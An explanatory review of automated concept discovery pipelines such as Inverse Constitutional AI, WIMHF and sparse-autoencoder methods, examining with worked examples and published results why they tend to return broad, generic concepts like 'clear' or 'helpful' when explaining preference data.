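# Why automated concept discovery from model behaviour returns broad, frequent concepts

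## How concept discovery pipelines work

Automated concept discovery pipelines take a large body of text, usually language model outputs or people's judgments of those outputs, and return a short list of plain-language phrases, called concepts, meant to explain it. Developers use these lists to find out what a model will learn from a dataset, or how one model's answers differ from another's. The lists are most needed for preference data, which companies use to train chatbots and to rank them on leaderboards. These data record which answer people preferred but not why. A reward model (a network trained to predict the choices) doesn't show the reasons either, and few people have time to read tens of thousands of long responses.

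Many pipelines return phrases like "helpful", "clear" or "thorough", which would fit almost any dataset. People may have chosen the clearer answers, or the pipeline might have returned much the same phrases whatever people chose. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how the pipeline processes candidate phrases between the raw data and the final list.

### One pair, two explanations

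Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to give the IRS, the US tax agency, a new address. Response A advises doing it promptly, mentions that there are several ways, and suggests checking the agency's website. Response B tells the user to fill in Form 8822 and mail it. An annotator picks B. The two responses and the label marking the preferred one make up a preference pair.

Annotators may have preferred B because it is clearer or because it names the form to file. B does both, so the label fits either explanation equally well, but the two explanations lead to different predictions for other pairs. If annotators reward clarity, they should also prefer the clearer of two answers about poetry. If they reward naming the form, they should prefer a rambling answer that names it to a crisp one that doesn't.

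Each explanation is a concept, which is a property of a response stated in natural language. A reader can judge whether the property is present or absent, or which of two responses shows it more strongly. Most pipelines use language models in two roles. The proposer generates candidate concepts from examples, and the validator checks whether a concept applies to each example in the data.

The validator's decisions give two numbers for every concept, which Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define formally. For each pair the validator votes A, B or "not applicable". Then:

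- prevalence = pairs with a vote for A or B ÷ all pairs
- accuracy = pairs where the vote matches the label ÷ pairs with a vote for A or B

Clifford and colleagues call prevalence "coverage", and other papers call it "relevance". For texts that don't come in pairs, prevalence is the share of texts to which the concept applies. In an invented example with 10,000 mixed pairs, "clearer" separates the responses in 7,000 pairs and identifies the preferred one in 4,200 of those, so its prevalence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%. "Names the form to file" separates the responses in 40 pairs and identifies the preferred one in 36 of those, so its prevalence is 0.4% and its accuracy is 90%.

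### Four meanings of "generic"

A generic concept applies to much of almost any dataset and provides little information about the particular dataset being studied. People use "generic" for four different properties.

A frequent concept is one with high prevalence. Prevalence depends on the dataset as much as on the concept. For example, "uses headings and bold type" may separate many pairs of chatbot answers but almost no pairs of one-line jokes.

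One concept is broader than another if, because of what the two concepts mean, every response that fits the second also fits the first. For example, "gives practical detail" is broader than "names the form to file". A broad concept can still be rare. "Mentions an animal" covers cats, horses and beetles, but it would hardly ever apply in a collection of tax questions.

A concept is vague when readers can't easily tell whether it applies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked human raters whether they could easily decide if a given response contains a concept. Clifford and colleagues measure how often two validator models agree that a concept applies and, when they do, how often they choose the same response. Vagueness is distinct from breadth, since "mentions an animal" is broad but easy to judge, while "has a wry undertone" is fairly narrow but hard to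 judge. Still, Clifford and colleagues note that the broader candidates in such pipelines are often the vaguer ones.

Last, a concept can be evaluative, meaning that it only restates "better". *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of comparing high-scoring student essays with low-scoring ones to learn how their styles differ. The finding that the first group "achieves higher scores" is true by definition and useless. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) encountered the same problem with preference data in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, and one of their prompts forbids rules such as "select the more useful sample".

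"Helpful" is generic in all four ways because it is broad, frequent, vague and evaluative. "Clearer" is frequent, fairly broad, somewhat vague and at least partly evaluative. Fixing one of these properties may not fix the others. For example, a prompt that bans evaluative rules will still allow "uses bullet points", no matter how common bullet points are.

### Proposing concepts and testing them

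The older family of pipelines has a language model write down concepts and then checks them against more data. It goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which describes how two collections of texts differ by searching for a hypothesis, such as "is military-related", that holds more often in collection D₁ than in collection D₀. Each hypothesis's score, called classification accuracy, is the probability that people given one random text from each collection would judge the hypothesis to be truer of the text from D₁.

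Their proposer was GPT-3, whose prompt could hold only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), so each prompt included just five texts from each collection. To make these small samples more informative, they first trained a classifier to tell the collections apart and drew some of the prompts from the texts it classified most confidently. They also cut each answer off at the first comma or full stop so that it would contain a single property. For each of the resulting 60 candidate hypotheses, a second model compared 400 random pairs of texts, judging every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the text in one position. The five best-scoring hypotheses became the output.

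Later pipelines have kept this division of labour. The proposer can write any concept but processes very little data. The validator then processes far more, but only to assess the concepts already proposed.

In the 2023 work, Zhong and colleagues added a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and introduced the word "validator". They also changed the measure of validity. The validator now checks one text at a time, and a hypothesis scores higher the more often it is true of texts in one collection than in the other. Relevance to the user's goal is rated separately, because two essay collections could differ in ways that have nothing to do with style when style is what the user wants to compare. The system again produces 60 hypotheses, using several prompts with different samples, and discards those whose difference in frequency is not statistically significant.

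Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), the pipeline of Findeis and colleagues, brings the approach to preference pairs. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles, the constitution. ICAI runs this backwards. It starts from the labels and looks for a list of at most *n* principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. There are five steps:

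1. Generation. The proposer sees one pair with its label and writes several rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. By default it does this under two prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, to get a wider range of rules. From the tax pair it might produce "select the response that names the required form" and "select the response that is clear and direct".
2. Clustering. Thousands of pairs yield many near-identical rules. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm (k-means) sorts the lists into a fixed number of groups.
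3. Subsampling. The pipeline keeps one rule from each group, at random, and discards the rest.
4. Testing. The validator reads each pair alongside a batch of the surviving rules. For every rule it votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
5. Filtering. The pipeline drops rules that are relevant to too few pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top *n*.

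The finished list is tested by giving it to a language model, which tries to label pairs of responses with it. Clifford and colleagues call this model the executor and stress how much it contributes. A flat list doesn't rank its principles, so the executor has to resolve any conflicts between them. It also has to apply its own standard of clarity when a principle tells it to prefer the clearer response.

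### Learning features and naming them afterwards

The other family of pipelines starts from text embeddings and only puts concepts into words at a late stage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and ICAI uses the same kind of list for clustering. In one widely used OpenAI model, each list has 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, which makes embeddings good for search and prediction. But the meaning is spread across all the numbers, so no single number stands for "names a form" or anything else a person would recognise.

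A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list in a more readable form. An autoencoder, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, is a network in two halves. The encoder converts the input *x* into another list *z*, the decoder rebuilds an approximation of *x* from *z*, and training makes the approximation as close as it can. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few entries of *z* may differ from zero for any one text. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum:

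*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant and each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers the network has learned. Together, these patterns form its dictionary. Most of the weights are zero, so a given text uses only a handful of patterns. This restriction reflects the idea that a dataset may involve many concepts but each text only a few. In practice, individual entries of *z* often track a single recognisable property.

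Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number that the network computes, from a concept, which is a description in words. A language model usually writes the description. It reads texts where the feature is strong and texts where it is weak, and describes what the strong ones share. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit discovery because the researcher doesn't have to specify the concept in advance.

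*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method: learn features from the texts, select those that predict an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and name only the selected ones. Its advantage is that the first two stages use all the data, whereas a proposer could read only a few examples at a time. The selection stage can use almost any statistical model, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that accounts for background variables the researcher chooses.

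Selecting features before naming them is safe only if each name matches its feature. Movva and colleagues measure this match by precision, which is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present, and recall, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. A name that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too generic has low precision. For example, "gives information" is too generic for a feature that detects form numbers, because it is true of many texts where the feature is inactive. Movva and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the feature's predictive power and the name's. This limit shrinks as the lower of precision and recall rises, so a predictive feature with a faithful name yields a predictive concept.

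*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that skips the training. It passes each text through a "reader" language model that already has an SAE with tens of thousands of features, most of them already named, and records each feature's highest value in the text. It then compares two models' outputs by counting which features occur more often in one set than in the other.

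What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, applies the learn-and-name approach to preference pairs in three steps. The first is to subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the differences. Each feature is positive if the property is stronger in response A and negative if it is stronger in B. The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

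In the second step, a language model names each feature by reading five pairs with extreme values and writing a short description of what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. A validator then tests each description on 300 other pairs, marking which response has more of the property, or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity and drops the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. In the third step, a regression estimates how strongly each feature predicts the label after controlling for the difference in length.

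WIMHF uses the preference labels only at that last step. ICAI's proposer is told from the start which response won and has to explain why, whereas WIMHF derives its features from the responses alone. Movva, Milli and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which are the ways the paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. The tax pair might activate a feature later named "gives concrete instructions instead of general advice". The concept "names the form to file" will appear only if one of the 32 entries happens to track it.

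### Where a specific concept can drop out

Suppose that annotators do reward answers that name the right form. The concept can still go missing at any of these stages:

- Variation in the data. If both responses to every tax question name the form, or neither does, no label can reveal that annotators care about it.
- Proposing. In a propose-and-test pipeline, the proposer has to write the concept down after reading one pair or a handful of texts. If it only ever writes "clear and direct", the validator never gets to test the form.
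- Merging. Clustering may group "names the required form" with "gives practical detail" and then keep the second. A small dictionary can have a similar effect when a single feature covers several properties.
- Scoring. A concept that separates 40 pairs in 10,000 may fall below a minimum prevalence, or rank behind one that separates thousands.
- Naming. A feature may track form numbers quite precisely and still end up as "provides specific information", because the model that read its five examples chose a wider phrase.

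## Evidence that pipelines return generic concepts

Two research groups have compared pipelines that rely on a language model's proposals with pipelines that start from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and both found that the language models' concepts were broader. The size of the difference is harder to judge, because each group was presenting its own SAE pipeline, and most of their numbers measure how well the concepts predict something, which a generic concept can do quite well.

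### ICAI and WIMHF on the same preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues ran ICAI and WIMHF on five preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four answers that one model wrote to reflect diverse values. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain judgments of helpfulness and safety. The Reddit dataset pairs comments that received very different numbers of upvotes.

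For each dataset, the researchers used each method's ten top-ranked concepts and the difference in length to predict the preference labels, then counted the concepts with a statistically significant effect. They also ran a joint regression on all twenty concepts, in which a concept counts only if it adds predictive information beyond the other concepts on both lists.

| Dataset | WIMHF alone | ICAI alone | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
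|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total (of 50) | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

These counts measure predictive power and lack of overlap, but not specificity. If a list contains "clear", "well explained" and "easy to follow", all three will mostly pick out the same pairs, and the regression may find only one of them significant. Generic concepts are prone to such overlap, so a low count is a hint that a list is generic. But ten narrow paraphrases of one idea would also get a low count, and ten broad, unrelated concepts could get a high one.

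The evidence on specificity comes from reading the lists of concepts. ICAI's significant concepts included "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity" on Arena and "directly answers the user's question with specifics" on Community Alignment. None of its Arena concepts mentioned Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type), which raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. None indicated that Arena users prefer unsafe answers, although WIMHF's largest effect on Arena was a 31-point drop for refusing a request. On Community Alignment, ICAI missed a 34-point drop for answers that emphasise environmental sustainability.

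Rarity can't explain all of these omissions. Markdown formatting separated the responses in 45% of Arena pairs, which made it WIMHF's most frequent feature in that dataset. Refusals separated 16% of pairs, and sustainability 13%. A pipeline that favoured frequent concepts should have returned the formatting concept.

A pipeline that returns "creativity and clarity" but misses the refusal effect doesn't show which labels to fix. When Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other scores held steady.

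The sustainability effect supports the SAE side less clearly. Three quarters of Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so the researchers doubt that indifference to the environment is the main explanation. The answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant, for instance when a user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, so the annotators' real reason may have been close to ICAI's generic "directly answers the user's question". The specific concept doesn't explain the annotators' choices better than the generic one, but it is still useful because a reward model trained on these data might learn to penalise any mention of sustainability.

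The result on PKU-SafeRLHF was the opposite of the overall result. Each method had eight significant concepts when tested alone, but in the joint regression all eight of ICAI's concepts remained significant and only four of WIMHF's did. The paper doesn't explain why, but judgments in a safety dataset may depend largely on a few broad qualities that ICAI's phrases capture well. Since both methods contributed significant concepts to the joint regressions, Movva and colleagues suggest that general and specific insights can be complementary.

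WIMHF also returns broad concepts. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predicted preferences consistently across its datasets. The description of its strongest positive feature on Community Alignment, worth 36 points, begins "directly answers prompts with concrete, practical suggestions". This nearly matches the ICAI concept that the researchers quote as an example of generality. The WIMHF description also excludes answers that turn the question into an ethical or systemic critique, which ties it to the dataset because the responses there differ in that way.

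The setup favoured WIMHF in some respects. WIMHF's concepts were the ten with the largest effects in a regression much like the one that produced the counts, while ICAI ranks its concepts without a regression. The paper describes a language model judging the responses only for ICAI's concepts, so the regression presumably used the SAE's own values for WIMHF's, and these can carry more information than a feature's name.

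The instructions for naming features also differed. WIMHF's prompt describes "is helpful" as not concrete enough, and its sample answers include "does not discuss sustainability or the environment" and "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing". Both answers are very close to effects that ICAI missed. The prompt can't have created those effects, because the features existed before the model named them and each name had to pass a fidelity test. But some of the difference in wording may come from the instructions rather than the SAE.

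Clifford and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original ICAI paper, ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, a set of preferences between answers to instructions. Under ICAI's default ranking, the top ten principles included "is more descriptive and elaborate", "provides detailed justification" and "uses clearer and more direct language". The same pool of candidates contained much narrower principles, such as "includes more specific hashtags", which made the top ten under a different selection rule. So the proposer had generated specific concepts, but the default ranking left them out. But many of the narrow principles were of little use. In one AlpacaEval run, at least half of the thirty selected principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs.

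### Describing how models differ

This pattern also appears outside preference labels. Jiang and colleagues compared methods for dataset diffing, or describing how one collection of texts differs from another. They looked for what distinguished each of three models (Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) from nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared LLaVA-Next, which handles images as well as text, with Vicuna-7B, the model its developers started from. They then compared coding answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated or deployed.

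The SAE pipeline took up to 200 features with the largest differences in frequency, renamed them, and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. In the two baselines, a language model read the responses to each prompt and listed how they differed. One baseline then summarised these lists in batches. The other sorted the differences into ten clusters and described each cluster. A language model judge then checked every hypothesis against every response. A hypothesis passed if its property was more frequent in one collection by more than one percentage point. For the three leading models, the comparison was with whichever other model showed the property most often.

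The averages below come from the paper's full lists of hypotheses that passed.

| Comparison | Measure | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | Average difference | 27 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| | Tokens processed | 3.5M | 25.3M | 27.5M |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | Average difference | 6 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| | Tokens processed | 0.7M | 1.7M | 1.3M |
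| With and without system prompt | Average difference | 17 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| | Tokens processed | 7.4M | 15.4M | 13.3M |

The methods often agreed on the most prominent differences. The SAE pipeline found that Grok-4 tends to end with an offer of further help, a difference of 46.3 points, and the clustering baseline found nearly the same habit at 46.1. Both also found that GPT-OSS-120B tends to use tables. For the three leading models, the clustering baseline's average was lower mainly because over half of its hypotheses had differences below 10 points. The summarising baseline found smaller differences throughout, with a maximum of 17.7 points.

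Jiang and colleagues report that SAE hypotheses passed the judge's check more often than the baselines' hypotheses when comparing many models, and about as often when comparing two collections. In the many-model comparison, ten SAE hypotheses passed, compared with nine from the summarising baseline and eleven from the clustering baseline. The SAE's higher pass rate therefore came from proposing fewer hypotheses that failed rather than from finding more differences.

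The researchers observed that SAE hypotheses were more granular, such as "asking clarifying question", while those from the language models described higher-level qualities such as "flawed reasoning". They didn't quantify the difference. Their explanation is that the baselines have to compress thousands of separate observations into a few phrases, and a short phrase that covers them all tends to lose what was distinctive. The clustering baseline gave an extreme example when it described LLaVA-Next's responses as either more complete and explanatory or significantly less helpful and more incomplete, which fits almost any response. The prompts may also have contributed, since the cluster-naming prompt called for the common theme, while the SAE pipeline's prompt called for descriptions specific enough to rule out other responses.

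A large frequency difference doesn't show that a property is specific either. The measure favours frequent properties, because a property must occur in at least 40% of a collection to be 40 points more common there. Some of the SAE's own hypotheses described frequent, trivial properties. For example, one finding about the evaluation prompt was that responses more often used "The" to introduce a problem statement, a difference of 18.8 points.

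A more specific answer is also not always better. In a test with known answers, Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others and scored how closely each method's answer matched the genre. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 out of 1, and the SAE's top five features scored 0.75. On a similar test with tones of voice, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE scored 0.80. For text rewritten in an "organized" tone, the SAE's top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which is specific but makes it harder to see that the text had simply become more organised.

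### Predicting clicks, ratings and party membership

Movva, Peng and colleagues ran a third comparison when they introduced HypotheSAEs, their general method for learning features from texts and naming the predictive ones. They asked which properties of headlines predict clicks, which properties of Yelp reviews predict star ratings, and which properties of US congressional speeches predict the speaker's party.

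Their baselines work in different ways. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then propose more from the examples that the earlier hypotheses got wrong. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its internal units. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, which a language model then names.

Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a validator applied them to texts that the methods hadn't seen. Of HypotheSAEs' 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. This test is fairer than the one between WIMHF and ICAI, because the same validator judged every method's named concepts. On the speeches, BERTopic cost $0.19 to run, HypotheSAEs $1.29, HypoGeniC $11.02 and NLParam $69.92.

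The Yelp results show why predictive power is a poor guide to specificity. HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than HypotheSAEs (78% against 76%), but its most predictive hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which does little more than describe a low rating. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices, which are problems a restaurant owner could act on.

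Three outside researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. They found 23 of HypotheSAEs' 30 (77%) both helpful and easy to interpret. BERTopic came second with seven of 11 (64%), so the gap in rates is much smaller than the gap in counts. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with other numerical features but kept the rest of the method, the names became more generic.

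The same five people developed HypotheSAEs and wrote the position paper by Peng and colleagues, so they have a stake in these results. The position paper cites this comparison as one of two positive results in its case for SAEs. However, they gave the baselines a budget of up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method.

### Measuring specificity

None of these experiments gave each concept a specificity score. One way to do so would be to check whether a concept would reappear in any dataset's list. Suppose someone runs the same pipeline on *N* datasets, and *n* of the resulting lists contain a given concept or a paraphrase of it. Then:

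specificity = log(*N* ÷ *n*)

Search engines use a similar formula to give rare words more weight than common ones. With 20 datasets and natural logarithms, a concept on every list scores 0, one on ten lists scores about 0.7, and one on a single list scores about 3. Deciding what counts as a paraphrase is the difficult part. "Gives practical steps" and "offers actionable advice" should probably count as the same concept, and a method that treats them as different will overstate how specific they are.

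Another option is to have the validator apply the concept to other datasets, then divide its prevalence in this dataset by its prevalence in the others. In the invented tax example, "clearer" separates 70% of pairs. If it separates 65% of pairs in other datasets, the ratio is barely above 1. "Names the form to file" separates 0.4% of pairs, but if it separates 0.01% in other datasets, the ratio is 40. This ratio depends on the data and the validator, whereas reappearance also depends on which concepts the pipeline tends to return. Comparing the two measures would therefore reveal a pipeline that lists "clear" for every dataset, whatever its prevalence.

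*EvalAgent* (2025) comes closest to the reappearance test. Its system searches the web for criteria for grading answers to particular instructions. To measure specificity, the paper pools the criteria that all the systems generated for all the datasets, calculates how rare each word is in that pool, and gives each criterion the score of its rarest word. "The response is clear" scores low because its words are common in the pool, while a criterion that names Form 8822 would score high. But the score depends on vocabulary, so replacing "clear" with "perspicuous" would make the same criterion look highly specific.

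When the score was calculated within each method's own pool, language models that had to produce extra criteria scored lower than those that stopped on their own, probably because the extra criteria repeated across instructions. This suggests that asking a proposer for more concepts may not by itself yield more specific ones.

In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a language model judge reads a document and a list of concepts that another system has predicted for it, then rates from 0 to 5 how well the list captures what the document is about. Concepts that could equally describe most other documents in the field earn no credit. For a legal text, five labels such as "legal language" should score only 1, even though all of them are true. Generic concepts are the right fault to penalise, but the judge sees only one document and has no direct evidence of what the others are like.

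Movva, Milli and colleagues chose 12 fairly general concepts and had a language model judge them on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, to measure whether people liked or disliked each property. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A concept that appears on every list can therefore still be informative about a dataset if people like it in some datasets and dislike it in others, so a reappearance test should record that direction along with the phrase.

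When researchers know the right answer in advance, they can check for concepts that are too broad or too narrow. Movva, Peng and colleagues labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then scored how well each method's concepts picked out the articles on each topic. They used F1, which combines precision and recall and so falls when a concept is too broad or too narrow. HypotheSAEs averaged 0.58, BERTopic 0.48, and NLParam and HypoGeniC 0.15 each. The errors HypotheSAEs made included a concept that was too narrow (New York highways, when the topic was roads across the north-eastern states) and one that was too broad (historical battles, when the topic was battles since 1800).

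Real preference data has no such answer key, but researchers can still test whether a concept fits the pairs it should explain better than it fits others. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, and WIMHF never used these notes. A language model judge found that 60.4% of the notes matched at least one of the four features active on that pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. If every feature were generic, the two rates would be about equal. Still, the 33.3% rate shows that a concept can match an annotator's stated reason and have little to do with the pair.

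## The language model's own preferences in proposing and checking concepts

In propose-and-test pipelines such as ICAI, the proposer's suggestions and the validator's votes depend partly on the data and partly on the models' training. Training makes words like "clear" and "helpful" likely in almost any context, so a proposer can suggest them on very little evidence, and a validator can make them look accurate even when they contain no information about the dataset.

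### Proposing as inference from a prior

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of the proposer. Before it reads any pairs, each concept has some probability of being the annotators' reason, called its prior. Each label then raises or lowers that probability, depending on how well the concept predicts the label. After *n* pairs that both concepts predict correctly, the odds between them are:

odds = (prior of specific ÷ prior of generic) × (fit of specific ÷ fit of generic)ⁿ

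Here "fit" is the probability that the concept gives to the label the annotator actually chose.

In the tax example again, with invented numbers, "clearer" has a prior of 0.2 and predicts each label with probability 0.6. "Names the form to file" has a prior of 0.001, because few datasets are about forms, but predicts each label with probability 0.95. The generic concept starts 200 times as likely as the specific one. Each pair in which the preferred answer is clearer and also names the form multiplies the odds in favour of the specific concept by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.58.

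| Relevant pairs read together | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 to 1 for "clearer" |
| 1 | 126 to 1 for "clearer" |
| 5 | 20 to 1 for "clearer" |
| 11 | 1.3 to 1 for "clearer" |
| 12 | 1.2 to 1 for "names the form" |

A proposer that reads one pair at a time will therefore name "clearer" every time, even if the form is the annotators' real reason. Reading every tax pair this way doesn't help, because the evidence from one prompt doesn't carry over to the next. If the proposer instead picked concepts at random in proportion to their odds, it would name the form about once in 127 relevant pairs, and the example dataset has only 40 such pairs.

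Twelve pairs is the best case because it assumes no exceptions. If an annotator once picks an answer that is less clear and doesn't name the form, the odds move back by a factor of eight, which cancels more than four supporting pairs. With a few such exceptions, it takes about 16 relevant pairs on average. A random sample would need about 3,000 pairs to include twelve about forms, and the other pairs would add support for "clearer". Longer prompts should therefore help most when their pairs are alike.

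Findeis and colleagues tried a longer prompt, giving ICAI's proposer five random pairs at once and asking for ten rules. The resulting principles reproduced the labels better on two of their four test datasets (from 66% to 72% and from 92% to 98%) and worse on the other two (from 87% to 83% and from 84% to 69%). Five random pairs will seldom share a specific reason, so the model predicts mixed results. But the scores varied a lot between runs, and they don't measure specificity.

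Real proposers are less rigid than this model. ICAI prompts for several rules per pair, so a narrow rule can appear further down the list, as the one about hashtags did in the AlpacaEval run. Instructions can also shift the prior. When Zhong and colleagues told their proposer what the user wanted to learn, the share of its hypotheses that they rated fully relevant rose from 52% to 79%.

In a test on individual Chatbot Arena users, Findeis and colleagues went further and used a prompt that banned generic rules and asked for rules tied to the topic of each pair. For one user, the best of six runs returned specific rules about avoiding anachronisms and explaining the word "plagiarism". But the median run still began with a generic rule, "provides a detailed and clear explanation", as did the worst, with "provides a clear and accurate explanation".

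### Where the prior comes from

Part of the prior probably comes from training chatbots on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes typicality bias, a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues. Annotators tend to favour responses that a model would have given high probability before any preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on these choices rewards conventional wording, such as the explanation "clear and direct", and collecting more preference data doesn't remove the bias.

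*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) identifies a second cause in the training formula itself. Preference training usually includes a penalty, called the KL term, for moving too far from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and that a share *p* of annotators prefers the first. In the standard formula, the trained model should then favour the first answer by odds of:

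(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If 60% of annotators prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time, although 40% of people preferred the other one. The paper proves the general result, that an answer with majority support becomes far more likely than its share of support would justify.

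Several measurements show this narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that, after preference training, the answers to a given question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples had preserved more variety. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-trained models have less conceptual diversity than the models they started from, and far less than human populations.

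Different models also converge on the same words. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six open models a creativity test that rewards unrelated words. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three model families. A pipeline's proposer and validator may therefore be less independent than they seem, even when they come from different developers.

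These studies measured stories, facts and word lists, not explanations of preference labels, so they suggest a strong prior but don't show how strong it is for concepts. Narrowing also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, on some datasets, some models produce outputs more varied than the data they should imitate.

Evidence from hypothesis generators is more limited. In *HypoForge*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026) scored several systems by how well their hypotheses matched reference hypotheses. Plain prompting scored 0.516. HypoGeniC, which revises its hypotheses using labelled examples, scored 0.472, so the revision brought no visible gain on this measure. However, every method received the same input, so plain prompting was not guessing without information.

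### How a vague principle borrows the validator's taste

Once "clearer" is a candidate principle, the validator has to decide which response in each pair is clearer. The principle includes no rule for weighing short sentences against a full explanation. The easiest way to decide is to vote for the response that seems better overall, and that vote will often match the annotator's.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) measured how often language models' preferences match people's. They had three models choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many backgrounds. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer.

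| Judge | Agreement with people | Average agreement with the other two judges | Chose the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

Suppose a pipeline tests the principle "choose the better response". This principle gives no information about the dataset, but a validator could apply it to nearly every pair and match about 70% of the labels. This is an inference, because Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test principles of this kind. ICAI's experiments included a similar case, a default annotator that receives no principles, only a request to pick the better output. With GPT-4o, it matched 73% of the labels in AlpacaEval.

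That score is high compared with those of real principles. When Findeis and colleagues searched for biases in 5,115 Arena pairs, favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" had an accuracy of 57% at a prevalence of 97%. Favouring numbered lists had an accuracy of 62% at a prevalence of 46%. An empty principle would probably beat both in accuracy and prevalence, and would rank very high by net correct votes.

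Most generic concepts have some content, so the discretion they leave the validator varies. "Names the form to file" leaves almost nothing to decide, while "clearer" leaves a good deal. Exam grading shows that a precise standard can limit this discretion. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap judges with a detailed rubric gave the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Exams have official answers, which mattered most in that rubric, so a written principle about conversation will rarely constrain a judge as tightly.

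ICAI's validator can answer "not relevant", but its prompt instructs it to vote on every rule "even if you are unsure". A validator that follows this instruction will guess on borderline pairs, probably according to its general preferences. This would raise the prevalence of a vague concept and move the concept's accuracy towards the rate at which the validator ordinarily agrees with the annotators.

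Clifford and colleagues assess vagueness partly by checking whether two validators choose the same response. Two models given no principle already agree on about 82% of pairs. They could agree just as often on which response is "clearer" without having the same idea of clarity, so 82% is a more sensible baseline for this test than the 50% expected from random choices.

The validator also has its own preferences. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, all three models favoured responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that embraced uncertainty, whereas people leaned slightly the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge to penalise responses that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI. If such a validator is asked which response is "more honest", it may reward a disclaimer that the annotators disliked.

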